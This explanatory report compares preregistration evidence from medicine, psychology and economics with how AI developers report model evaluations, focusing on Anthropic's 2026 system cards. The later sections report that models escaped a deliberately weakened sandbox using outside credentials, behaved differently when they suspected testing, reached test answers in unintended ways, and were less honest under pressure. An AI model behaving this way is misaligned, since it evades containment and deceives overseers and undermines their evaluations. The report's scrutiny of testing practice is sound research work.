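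## What preregistration changed in medicine and psychology

AI proposals such as PREP-Eval draw on the experience of medicine, psychology and economics with preregistration. These fields have used it for long enough that researchers can compare registered studies with unregistered ones. The results are mixed, partly because "preregistration" covers three different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What researchers fix in advance | Who assesses it before the results exist |
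|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Basic facts, such as the study's purpose, design and main outcomes | Often nobody |
| Detailed analysis plan | The exact measures, exclusions and statistical methods as well | Often nobody |
| Registered Report | A full plan, usually revised after peer review | Reviewers and a journal editor, who decide at this stage whether to publish |

A journal accepts a Registered Report before the researchers have any results, so they have much less to gain from a positive finding.

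### Heart trials before and after 2000

Medical trials usually measure several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The primary outcome is the one the researchers mainly use to judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

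The likely explanation is that researchers who had not declared a primary outcome could choose one after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so almost half might have been able to report a success if they had been free to choose. Luck probably accounts for some of these benefits, as it does whenever researchers run many tests.

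Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60 percent before 2000 and 64 percent after), so it is unlikely that newer drugs faced tougher comparisons. Kaplan and Irvin found it harder to rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

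The later trials also tended to measure different outcomes. By a rough count from the paper's tables, 14 of the 30 earlier trials had death or serious illness as the primary outcome, and the rest used measurements such as blood pressure or artery width. Among the later trials, 21 of 25 used death or serious illness, which is harder to improve. But this shift doesn't explain the decline, because successes also became rarer among the trials that measured death or serious illness, falling from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

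The timing of registration is a further difficulty. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so they can't have registered there at the start. They may still have registered before anyone knew the results, but Kaplan and Irvin checked only that the trials had registered before publication. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. Registration was probably one of several causes.

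### Outcomes switched after registration

A registered outcome limits researchers only if they report it. Outcome switching means replacing, dropping or adding outcomes without telling the reader. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked for it in every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared each article with the pre-trial protocol or, if that was not public, the registry entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a checklist for trial reports that requires authors to declare any change of outcome.

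Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The published papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
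|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 2 | 2 |

The journals with more public protocols also had better reporting of primary outcomes. This fits the idea that a detailed public plan helps, but the comparison covers only five journals, two of them with very few trials, and they may attract different kinds of research. Even the *New England Journal*, which had the best reporting of primary outcomes, published only 47 percent of the planned secondary outcomes.

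One of its trials tested a hepatitis C drug. The researchers had planned to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the article reported the figure for the fourth week of treatment. In disputing the criticism, the editors treated the two time points as the same. A registry entry that listed only "virus levels at week 4" would have fit either one.

The *New England Journal* also argued that any interested reader could compare the documents. The comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones, as editors at *Annals* objected, but CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome as long as they declare it.

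A discrepancy does not prove bias. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge the researchers' motives, and some changes may have been harmless or careless. They cite a 2015 review that includes eight studies of whether switching helped researchers report significant results. It did in half the trials, which the reviewers thought was probably an underestimate.

Psychologists also depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. The journal had given all these articles a preregistration badge, so a reader who relied on it would have had the wrong impression of most of them.

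### What the CONSORT checklist improved

The CONSORT checklist dates from 1996 and is the closest medical equivalent of a reporting format such as STREAM. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed the checklist with journals that did not. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

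Some of the significant differences were large. Trials in endorsing journals were 81 percent more likely to explain adequately how they concealed the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling patients, and 61 percent more likely to explain their sample size. Both details help readers judge whether to trust a result.

None of the evaluations assigned the checklist at random, so endorsing journals may just be better journals with more careful editors. Many of the evaluations were also of low or unclear quality. Three of the review's five authors lead the group that developed CONSORT, though they are open about the weaknesses. Endorsement often meant little more than a recommendation in the instructions to authors, and the reviewers had too little information to measure whether editors enforced it.

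The checklist probably makes reports somewhat more complete, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the latest version of the guideline, still describes reporting as inadequate. Goldacre and colleagues also found widespread outcome switching in journals that endorsed a checklist with an item against the practice.

### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration

Registered Reports show the largest difference in psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary articles but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

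Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports contain fewer false positives or are less affected by publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and not others. Publication bias would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If 44 percent of all tested hypotheses succeeded and journals published every success, they would have to publish only about one in 30 failures to reach a 96 percent success rate. False positives or differences in the questions studied probably explain part of the gap. Researchers may choose a Registered Report to test a risky idea or repeat a doubtful experiment, and both are likely to produce more negative results in any format.

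Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with unregistered ones on related topics from the same year, excluding Registered Reports. In the preregistered studies, 69 percent of results were positive, compared with 68 percent in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

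The method may have hidden a real difference. For the preregistered studies, the team counted only planned hypotheses whose results it could find in the article. Suppose researchers register ten hypotheses, five succeed, and they leave three of the five failures out of the article. Their success rate would look like 71 percent instead of 50. For the unregistered studies, the team had no plan to start from and counted nearly all the results in the article, apart from checks and exploratory tests.

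Preregistered studies did differ in their planning. Researchers used a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants they needed to detect an effect, in 55 percent of preregistered studies and 23 percent of the others. The median sample was 216 people in preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Writing a plan may encourage researchers to think about sample size, but van den Akker and colleagues point out that researchers who preregister may already be more conscientious.

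Some studies of ordinary preregistration have found fewer positive results. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) reported 64 percent positive results in preregistered articles and 79 percent in others, but their preregistered group included some Registered Reports and they did not match the articles by topic. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of 515 studies linking brain measurements to psychology, found at least one significant result in 81 percent of the 26 preregistered studies and 97 percent of the rest. Three of the preregistered studies were replications, and none of the others were. If all three found no effect, the figure for the other 23 would be 91 percent, much closer to that of the unregistered studies.

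Registered Reports tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but the closest matched comparison for ordinary preregistration found no significant difference in either. Vaccaro writes that early evidence of both patterns in preregistered studies suggests preregistration is working, which overstates the evidence for ordinary preregistration.

### A registry number or an analysis plan

Economists often register a trial without a detailed analysis plan, so registration and analysis plans can be studied separately. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of these had an analysis plan.

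They looked for signs of p-hacking, adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. If many researchers do this, results will pile up just above the threshold for significance and be scarce just below it. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern. But among registered trials, the share of borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a plan.

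Publication bias was also lower among registered trials that had a plan. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that a significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when a registered trial had no plan, and 1.38 times as likely when it had one.

This is some of the best evidence that detail matters, but it has several weaknesses. Brodeur and colleagues did not preregister this part of their study, which they call exploratory. The difference appeared at the usual 5 percent threshold for significance but not at the looser 10 percent one. Trials with a plan also did no better on the borderline test than unregistered trials, so the registered trials without plans may have been unusually poor. Economists who chose to write a plan may have been more careful anyway, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory.

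The definition of preregistration was also generous. A trial counted if its researchers registered it before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before the trial began. Many registrations were vague, for example listing "health outcomes" instead of the number of cardiac arrests. About a third of the results in the preregistered articles were for outcomes that the researchers had not registered.

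### Detail, outside checks and penalties

The evidence for detailed plans is stronger than the evidence for registration alone. The economics results and the hepatitis trial both suggest this. The trial's plan was worded precisely enough for outsiders to see that the article reported something else.

Comparing the plan with the report clearly uncovers problems. Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 87 percent of trials that had already passed peer review at leading journals. It is less certain whether regular checks would make researchers report more honestly, because neither Goldacre and colleagues nor Claesen and colleagues tested that. Registered Reports combine a detailed plan with early outside review and a promise of publication, so the large difference Scheel and colleagues found can't show which matters most.

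A penalty for omission has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies compared researchers who faced a penalty with those who did not. Most of the evidence comes from settings without one. The five journals endorsed CONSORT but still published articles that violated it, and two of them rejected every correction letter.

A weak requirement may also achieve little. From January 2018 the American Economic Association's journals required researchers to register field experiments, but only 35 percent of the test results that Brodeur and colleagues collected from these journals came from preregistered articles. Some researchers had presumably submitted before the rule began, and others could satisfy it by registering after the trial ended. A rule that excluded late registrations would be a better test of whether penalties work.

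### Why AI tests are a harder case

The benefits in medicine may not carry over fully to AI, because AI tests are much cheaper and more private. The heart trials each cost more than $500,000 a year and involved patients and outside doctors, so a team that disliked its results could not quietly rerun the trial and could only choose which measured outcomes to report. An AI developer can rerun a test in private. Goldacre and colleagues could find missing outcomes because the trials' plans named them, but they could not have found a trial that nobody had registered or published.

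AI developers also often test their own models. Kaplan and Irvin studied trials funded by a public institute and warn that their conclusions may not apply to company-sponsored trials. Brodeur and colleagues cite a more relevant 2022 study by Oostrom, which found that registration requirements reduced bias towards the sponsor's product in drug trials. This is encouraging, but drug companies need a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, while AI developers usually decide for themselves whether their test results justify a release.

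Drug companies hope to find an effect, so effective preregistration should produce more null results in their trials. AI developers benefit from low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, so there it should produce more high scores. The larger samples that van den Akker and colleagues found in preregistered studies may therefore be one of the most useful benefits for AI, since a small test can easily miss a dangerous capability.

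Finally, AI models change within weeks. The ALLHAT blood-pressure trial began in 1993 and reported its main results in 2002, and doctors could still prescribe the drugs it had tested. In the psychology comparison, preregistered articles took an average of 258 days from submission to acceptance. The correction letters that medical journals did publish appeared after a median of 99 days. By then a developer may have replaced the model, and a correction would come too late to affect its release. A Registered Report for AI would need reviewers who can check results within days.

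## How closely developers follow these formats

Goldacre and colleagues could check medical articles against plans the researchers had filed in advance. AI developers seldom publish such plans, so auditors have to check their reports against a list of what a good report should contain.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM checklist to grade the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). They graded one report per company and included only companies that had promised to test for these risks and had published enough to grade. Some competitors had released no report on their main model, or one with too little detail about such tests. The results therefore describe some of the best reporting of the time.

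Because time was short, one analyst instead of the usual two did the first round of grading for Gemini, but all three then discussed that report in detail. They sent each company's safety team a summary of its grades, with reasons, and considered any objections before settling the final grades. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well, but they were also judging how useful their own checklist was. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company broke a promise.

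| Model | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, on laboratory biology (its best result) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test and a weapons-knowledge test (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The totals differ because some of STREAM's 28 criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. Three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones. Another three apply only if there is a human baseline, and two only if there isn't. A test with one kind of grader and a human baseline therefore has 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria, which is presumably why Reed and colleagues count 23 overall. For a multiple-choice test without a human baseline, the six criteria on graders and the three on human baselines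 don't apply, which leaves 19, the total for the two Gemini tests in the table.

Reed and colleagues also recorded the highest grade that any test received on each criterion. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one test met it fully. Most tests did much worse, so each company could have improved its report just by copying the others' reporting practices. For the virology test, for example, Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human baseline but no labelled intervals.

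Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its level was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test than the model did, as Reed and colleagues disclose in a caption. Even so, few readers of Google's chart would have guessed that the model was near or above expert level on most of these tests.

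No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of them: giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion.

The lack of a sample question was most serious for private tests. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons, and readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. With so few questions, a score of 70 percent would also have a 95 percent margin of error of about 16 points either way.

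Developers may have security or commercial reasons for leaving out elicitation details, but the third gap looks easier to fill. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally before it tests a model. Under the non-binding registration that Reed and colleagues propose, OpenAI could publish these thresholds and still weigh all the evidence together afterwards.

For example, a developer might register that beating experts on two virology tests would be a warning sign. If the model then beat them, the developer could still argue that the tests were too easy, but it would have to explain why it had thought otherwise a month earlier. Preregistration is a modest request, and it would be most useful for borderline results, which are the easiest to argue either way.

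Three reports on one kind of risk are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues say their findings may not be representative. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

### Missing settings in 100,000 scores

Reuel and colleagues used the software behind Evaluation Cards for a much broader but shallower audit, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of their paper gives 101,955). For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether the public record contained the minimum settings needed to repeat the test. These are the temperature and the maximum answer length, plus the harness, the evaluation plan and the run limits if the test is agentic.

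| What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one minimum setting | 96.5% |
| Combinations lacking the maximum answer length | 95.6% |
| Combinations lacking the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agentic combinations lacking the evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |

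The database had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For those pairs, the developers' records contained none of the minimum settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of them on average.

Some of this gap may come from how results enter the database. Many outside testers use standard evaluation software, which can export its settings along with the scores, while a developer may state a setting only in the text of a long PDF. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, gives the token budget for at least one test. Developers do sometimes publish settings, then, but someone comparing models in the database has none from developers to work with.

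The 10.7 percent figure for documentation, about three of the 28 fields, is weaker evidence. The database had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had none. Its creators may still have documented it thoroughly in a paper that the software did not match.

Outsiders rarely confirm a developer's score. Only 180 pairs, less than 0.4 percent of those in the database, have results from both sides. Many of the other pairs have scores only from outsiders, so the share of developers' claims that outsiders have checked is higher. Results that only the developer has reported are most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1 percent) and general ones (12.5 percent), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8 percent). The figure for agentic benchmarks is the most worrying because the harness can greatly change their scores, as ARC Prize found, and the audit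 found no evaluation plan or limits for any of them.

When a second organisation reported the same metric, the two scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases, or 52 percent. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure of 7.2 percent for all pairs with results from more than one party, probably because many of these pairs share no metric that could be compared. Chance and different settings will explain some of the 94 disagreements, but a reader who doesn't have the settings can't tell which ones.

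### Transparency scores with changed indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100, with one point for each indicator. It covers much more than testing, including the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers prepared the first edition in 2023 by collecting public information on ten companies, scoring it and letting the companies contest the scores. For the 2024 edition, they instead asked companies to submit reports on the indicators. Fourteen did, and their reports included some information that had not been public.

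The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) appeared in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 (Stanford University, 2025), but this doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open. The new edition added indicators for new developments and made several others harder to satisfy. It also included four companies that had never been in the index before: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney.

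New entrants could account for much of the fall. If those four companies had averaged 20 points, the other nine would have averaged about 49, so the newcomers would explain half of the 18-point drop. Harder indicators could explain the rest. The drop from 58 to 40 therefore doesn't show whether companies became less open. That would require scoring the same companies in both years with the same indicators. The 40 still gives some indication of how far companies are from meeting the current list.

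The 2024 edition is more encouraging for supporters of fixed formats. An outside group chose the items and published the scores, and companies responded by preparing standard reports and disclosing new facts. But the Stanford researchers conclude from the 2025 results that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and they see little sign of industry-wide incentives.

### Anthropic's 2026 system cards

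Anthropic's cards are now much longer than most earlier model reports. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The assessment below is this reference's own reading of Anthropic's recent cards, based on the passages quoted. It covers whether the company reports every test, why it chose the tests, how it set up the model, and how it handles repeated runs and uncertainty. Falsification conditions come afterwards.

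In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, Anthropic states that the model matches or beats two earlier models "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This would be true whether Anthropic reported every cyber test it ran or left out some on which the new model did worse. A sentence such as "we ran 14 cyber evaluations and report all 14" would remove the doubt.

Anthropic also publishes unfavorable findings that it could easily have left out. It reports that, in its tests of AI agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. In the earlier card, it describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

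The reasons for choosing tests are clearest for biology. The Mythos 5.1 card groups its automated biology tests by threat, with one set for help with known weapons and another for help with novel ones, so a reader can see which conclusion each test is meant to support. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes some alignment scenarios that the company added and modelled on real incidents. This is also a good reason for choosing a test, because a failure that has already happened is better evidence of a test's relevance than its popularity is.

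On elicitation, Anthropic usually identifies which configuration it tested, but its description of Mythos 5.1 is inconsistent. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos, compared with Fable, as "the same model with more permissive safeguards", but the methods section states that Mythos "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". If Mythos still refuses some requests because of its training, a low score from it would be weaker evidence of safety than the same score from the separate helpful-only version, which Anthropic used for at least one test in the card, on influence campaigns.

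Comparisons with rivals' models are less controlled. Anthropic says that figures for other developers' models are "generally drawn from those developers' published results or public leaderboards". This is cheaper than testing every rival model and avoids the suspicion that Anthropic prompted them badly. But the scores may come from different harnesses and budgets, and the audit by Reuel and colleagues suggests that readers will often be unable to find out whether they do.

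Anthropic's announcements follow reporting formats less closely than its cards do. The Opus 5.5 announcement reports that the model cut a web app's loading times in 39 of 40 attempts, while the older Opus 5 "made smaller improvements that also altered the app's behavior". It gives no number for Opus 5, so readers can't calculate the difference. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it cited an unnamed security firm's finding that every other frontier model the firm tried had missed one in six of the bugs Mythos found. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of bugs and the names of the other models.

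### Counting runs and correcting mistakes

When a developer gives the number of questions, readers can work out some of the uncertainty themselves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on a test with 1,829 published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 percent. The margin of error on the difference is roughly two points, so the 8.3-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. "A 10 percent increase in flaws found" and "a 44 percent reduction in flaws missed" are equally accurate descriptions of this result.

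Such calculations are not useful for a second set of results. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, but their improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be.

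But the 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. More runs would not fix that, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get the same low score every time.

The clearest evidence about repeated attempts comes from a correction to a score for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran the model on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, in several configurations, and the model's card gave the highest single-agent score. In March 2026 Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating, found nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and marked them wrong. The correction adds that "only the best-scoring single-agent config was re-verified". This tells readers that the published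 score is the best of several, which many reports would leave unclear, but they still need the other scores to judge how much of its lead was luck.

Anthropic lists changes of this kind at the front of its cards:

| Card | Date of card | Date of correction | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | Scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and a statement about training data |
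| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 | BrowseComp score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent for one agent, and from 82.62 to 82.07 for several |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 3 June 2026 | The budget for one test, from 1 million tokens to no limit |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | The effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one test, from "max" to "high" |

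The Opus 4.5 correction was the most serious. Anthropic had written that the only ARC-AGI-1 questions it trained the model on were the public training questions. It had also trained on the public test questions, and the original chart showed scores on the public test set, so those scores seem to have covered questions the model had already seen. Anthropic replaced them with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

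All of these corrections came within about three weeks, much faster than medical journals published the letters from Goldacre and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, which was correcting its own document and had no editor to persuade. Still, the BrowseComp entry is close to a good deviation record, since it includes the old score, the new score, the reason for the change and the part of the test that Anthropic did not recheck.

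A checklist can give a developer credit for reporting a detail that is wrong. Before 3 June, a grader could have credited Anthropic for stating a token limit on that test, although the limit was wrong and only someone with access to the run logs could have known. Anthropic also had to correct its statement of which effort level produced Fable 5's best score, a detail that a reader would use to look for selective reporting.

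### Scores that reach a threshold

A falsification condition would have made one result in the September cards much easier to judge. Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The score was "within the range associated with our Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, with models scoring too close to the top for it to distinguish between them, and because the people the model tried to influence were simulated.

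Both objections are reasonable. A simulated voter may be easier to persuade than a real one. But Anthropic must have known that the targets were simulated before it ran the test, and it could have decided then how much a high score would count. If every high score on this test is inconclusive, the test can only provide evidence of low risk. A plan could have avoided this by requiring a further study with human participants if the score fell in the Tier 2 range. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result and its reasoning, without which readers would not have known there was anything to dispute.

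Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, partly because the model "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The Mythos card had appeared three weeks earlier. A published list of such weaknesses can work a little like a registered plan, because readers can check whether the developer applies the same standard to the next model. For this to work well, the developer would also have to state how many weaknesses a model could overcome before crossing the threshold.

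Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on 9 November. Blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card's results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still a poor judge of which ideas were new.

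thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have put it above. The blogger also worries that a series of small improvements will never prompt a change of conclusion, and doubts that the method would catch a dangerous step in advance. A single sentence could go some way to meeting this objection, for example a commitment to treat any report that scores 6 or more for feasibility as evidence for CB-2. Such a number would be somewhat arbitrary. It would still be better to argue about it before the results than to learn after each release that the latest score was not high enough.

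### A threshold with a number but no method

Even a threshold with an exact number can leave a developer a good deal of discretion. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI doubles the pace of progress in the company's own research. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its internal use of Mythos 5.2 had this effect. According to thezvi, the estimate of the acceleration in the model's card was 1.88 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

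thezvi argues that Anthropic can't rule out a doubling on these numbers. Under the rule in the invented hacking test, that would have been the official conclusion. Anthropic has a possible reply, because in the Opus 5.5 card it had described the threshold as a sustained acceleration that is "AI-attributable". Progress may also have sped up because the company hired more people or bought more computing power. An estimate of 1.88 for progress as a whole would then overstate the part due to AI.

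According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed the day after the release that it had met the threshold after all. The disclosure was in an update to its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. The policy applies when Anthropic can "observe or expect" the acceleration, and the company said it expected this from future models and its overall rate of progress, not from what it had observed in current models.

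Anthropic had therefore fixed the number in advance, but not the rules for treating an interval that included it, separating AI's contribution, or deciding when an expectation was strong enough to count. The answer depended on these three rules, which a developer could register without knowing how capable its next model would be.

Outside testing helped less than it could have, partly because some of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, including the model's success on an internal set of research tasks. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, which was a cautious way to assess danger. It thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was not certain. thezvi suspects that METR could run few tests of its own. An outside evaluator who relies on the developer's figures can offer a useful second interpretation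 of them but cannot confirm them.

### A registered trial with 153 novices

There are few known examples of frontier evaluations with a public plan. In the Evaluation Cards database, Reuel and colleagues found that the field for a registered plan was filled in for 0.0 percent of benchmarks. This is weak evidence about how many plans exist, because the database field is new and the software may have had no source of links to collect. Researchers who study evaluations do sometimes register their work. For example, Reuel and colleagues preregistered their literature review, which narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52.

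The closest thing to a registered dangerous-capability evaluation is a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026. They tested 153 novices to see whether access to AI helped them with biological laboratory work. On the primary outcome, 5.2 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. In an unplanned analysis, they estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at an individual task.

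If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people and five among 76. The primary outcome was so difficult that almost nobody achieved it, which leaves the result compatible with anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six. The trial could easily have missed a benefit large enough to matter.

Without a registered primary outcome, a developer that wanted to reassure people could have emphasized that novices with AI did slightly worse, while someone who wanted to raise the alarm could have emphasized that AI made them 40 percent more likely to succeed. Registration shows which result was the planned test, so readers know to treat the 40 percent figure as exploratory.

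The 1.4-fold difference is the more worrying result, and it matters for a claim that AI is safe even if nobody planned the analysis, because the planned one was too imprecise to exclude a real effect. Researchers could test it in a new trial, with success on individual tasks registered as the primary outcome and enough participants to detect a difference of that size.
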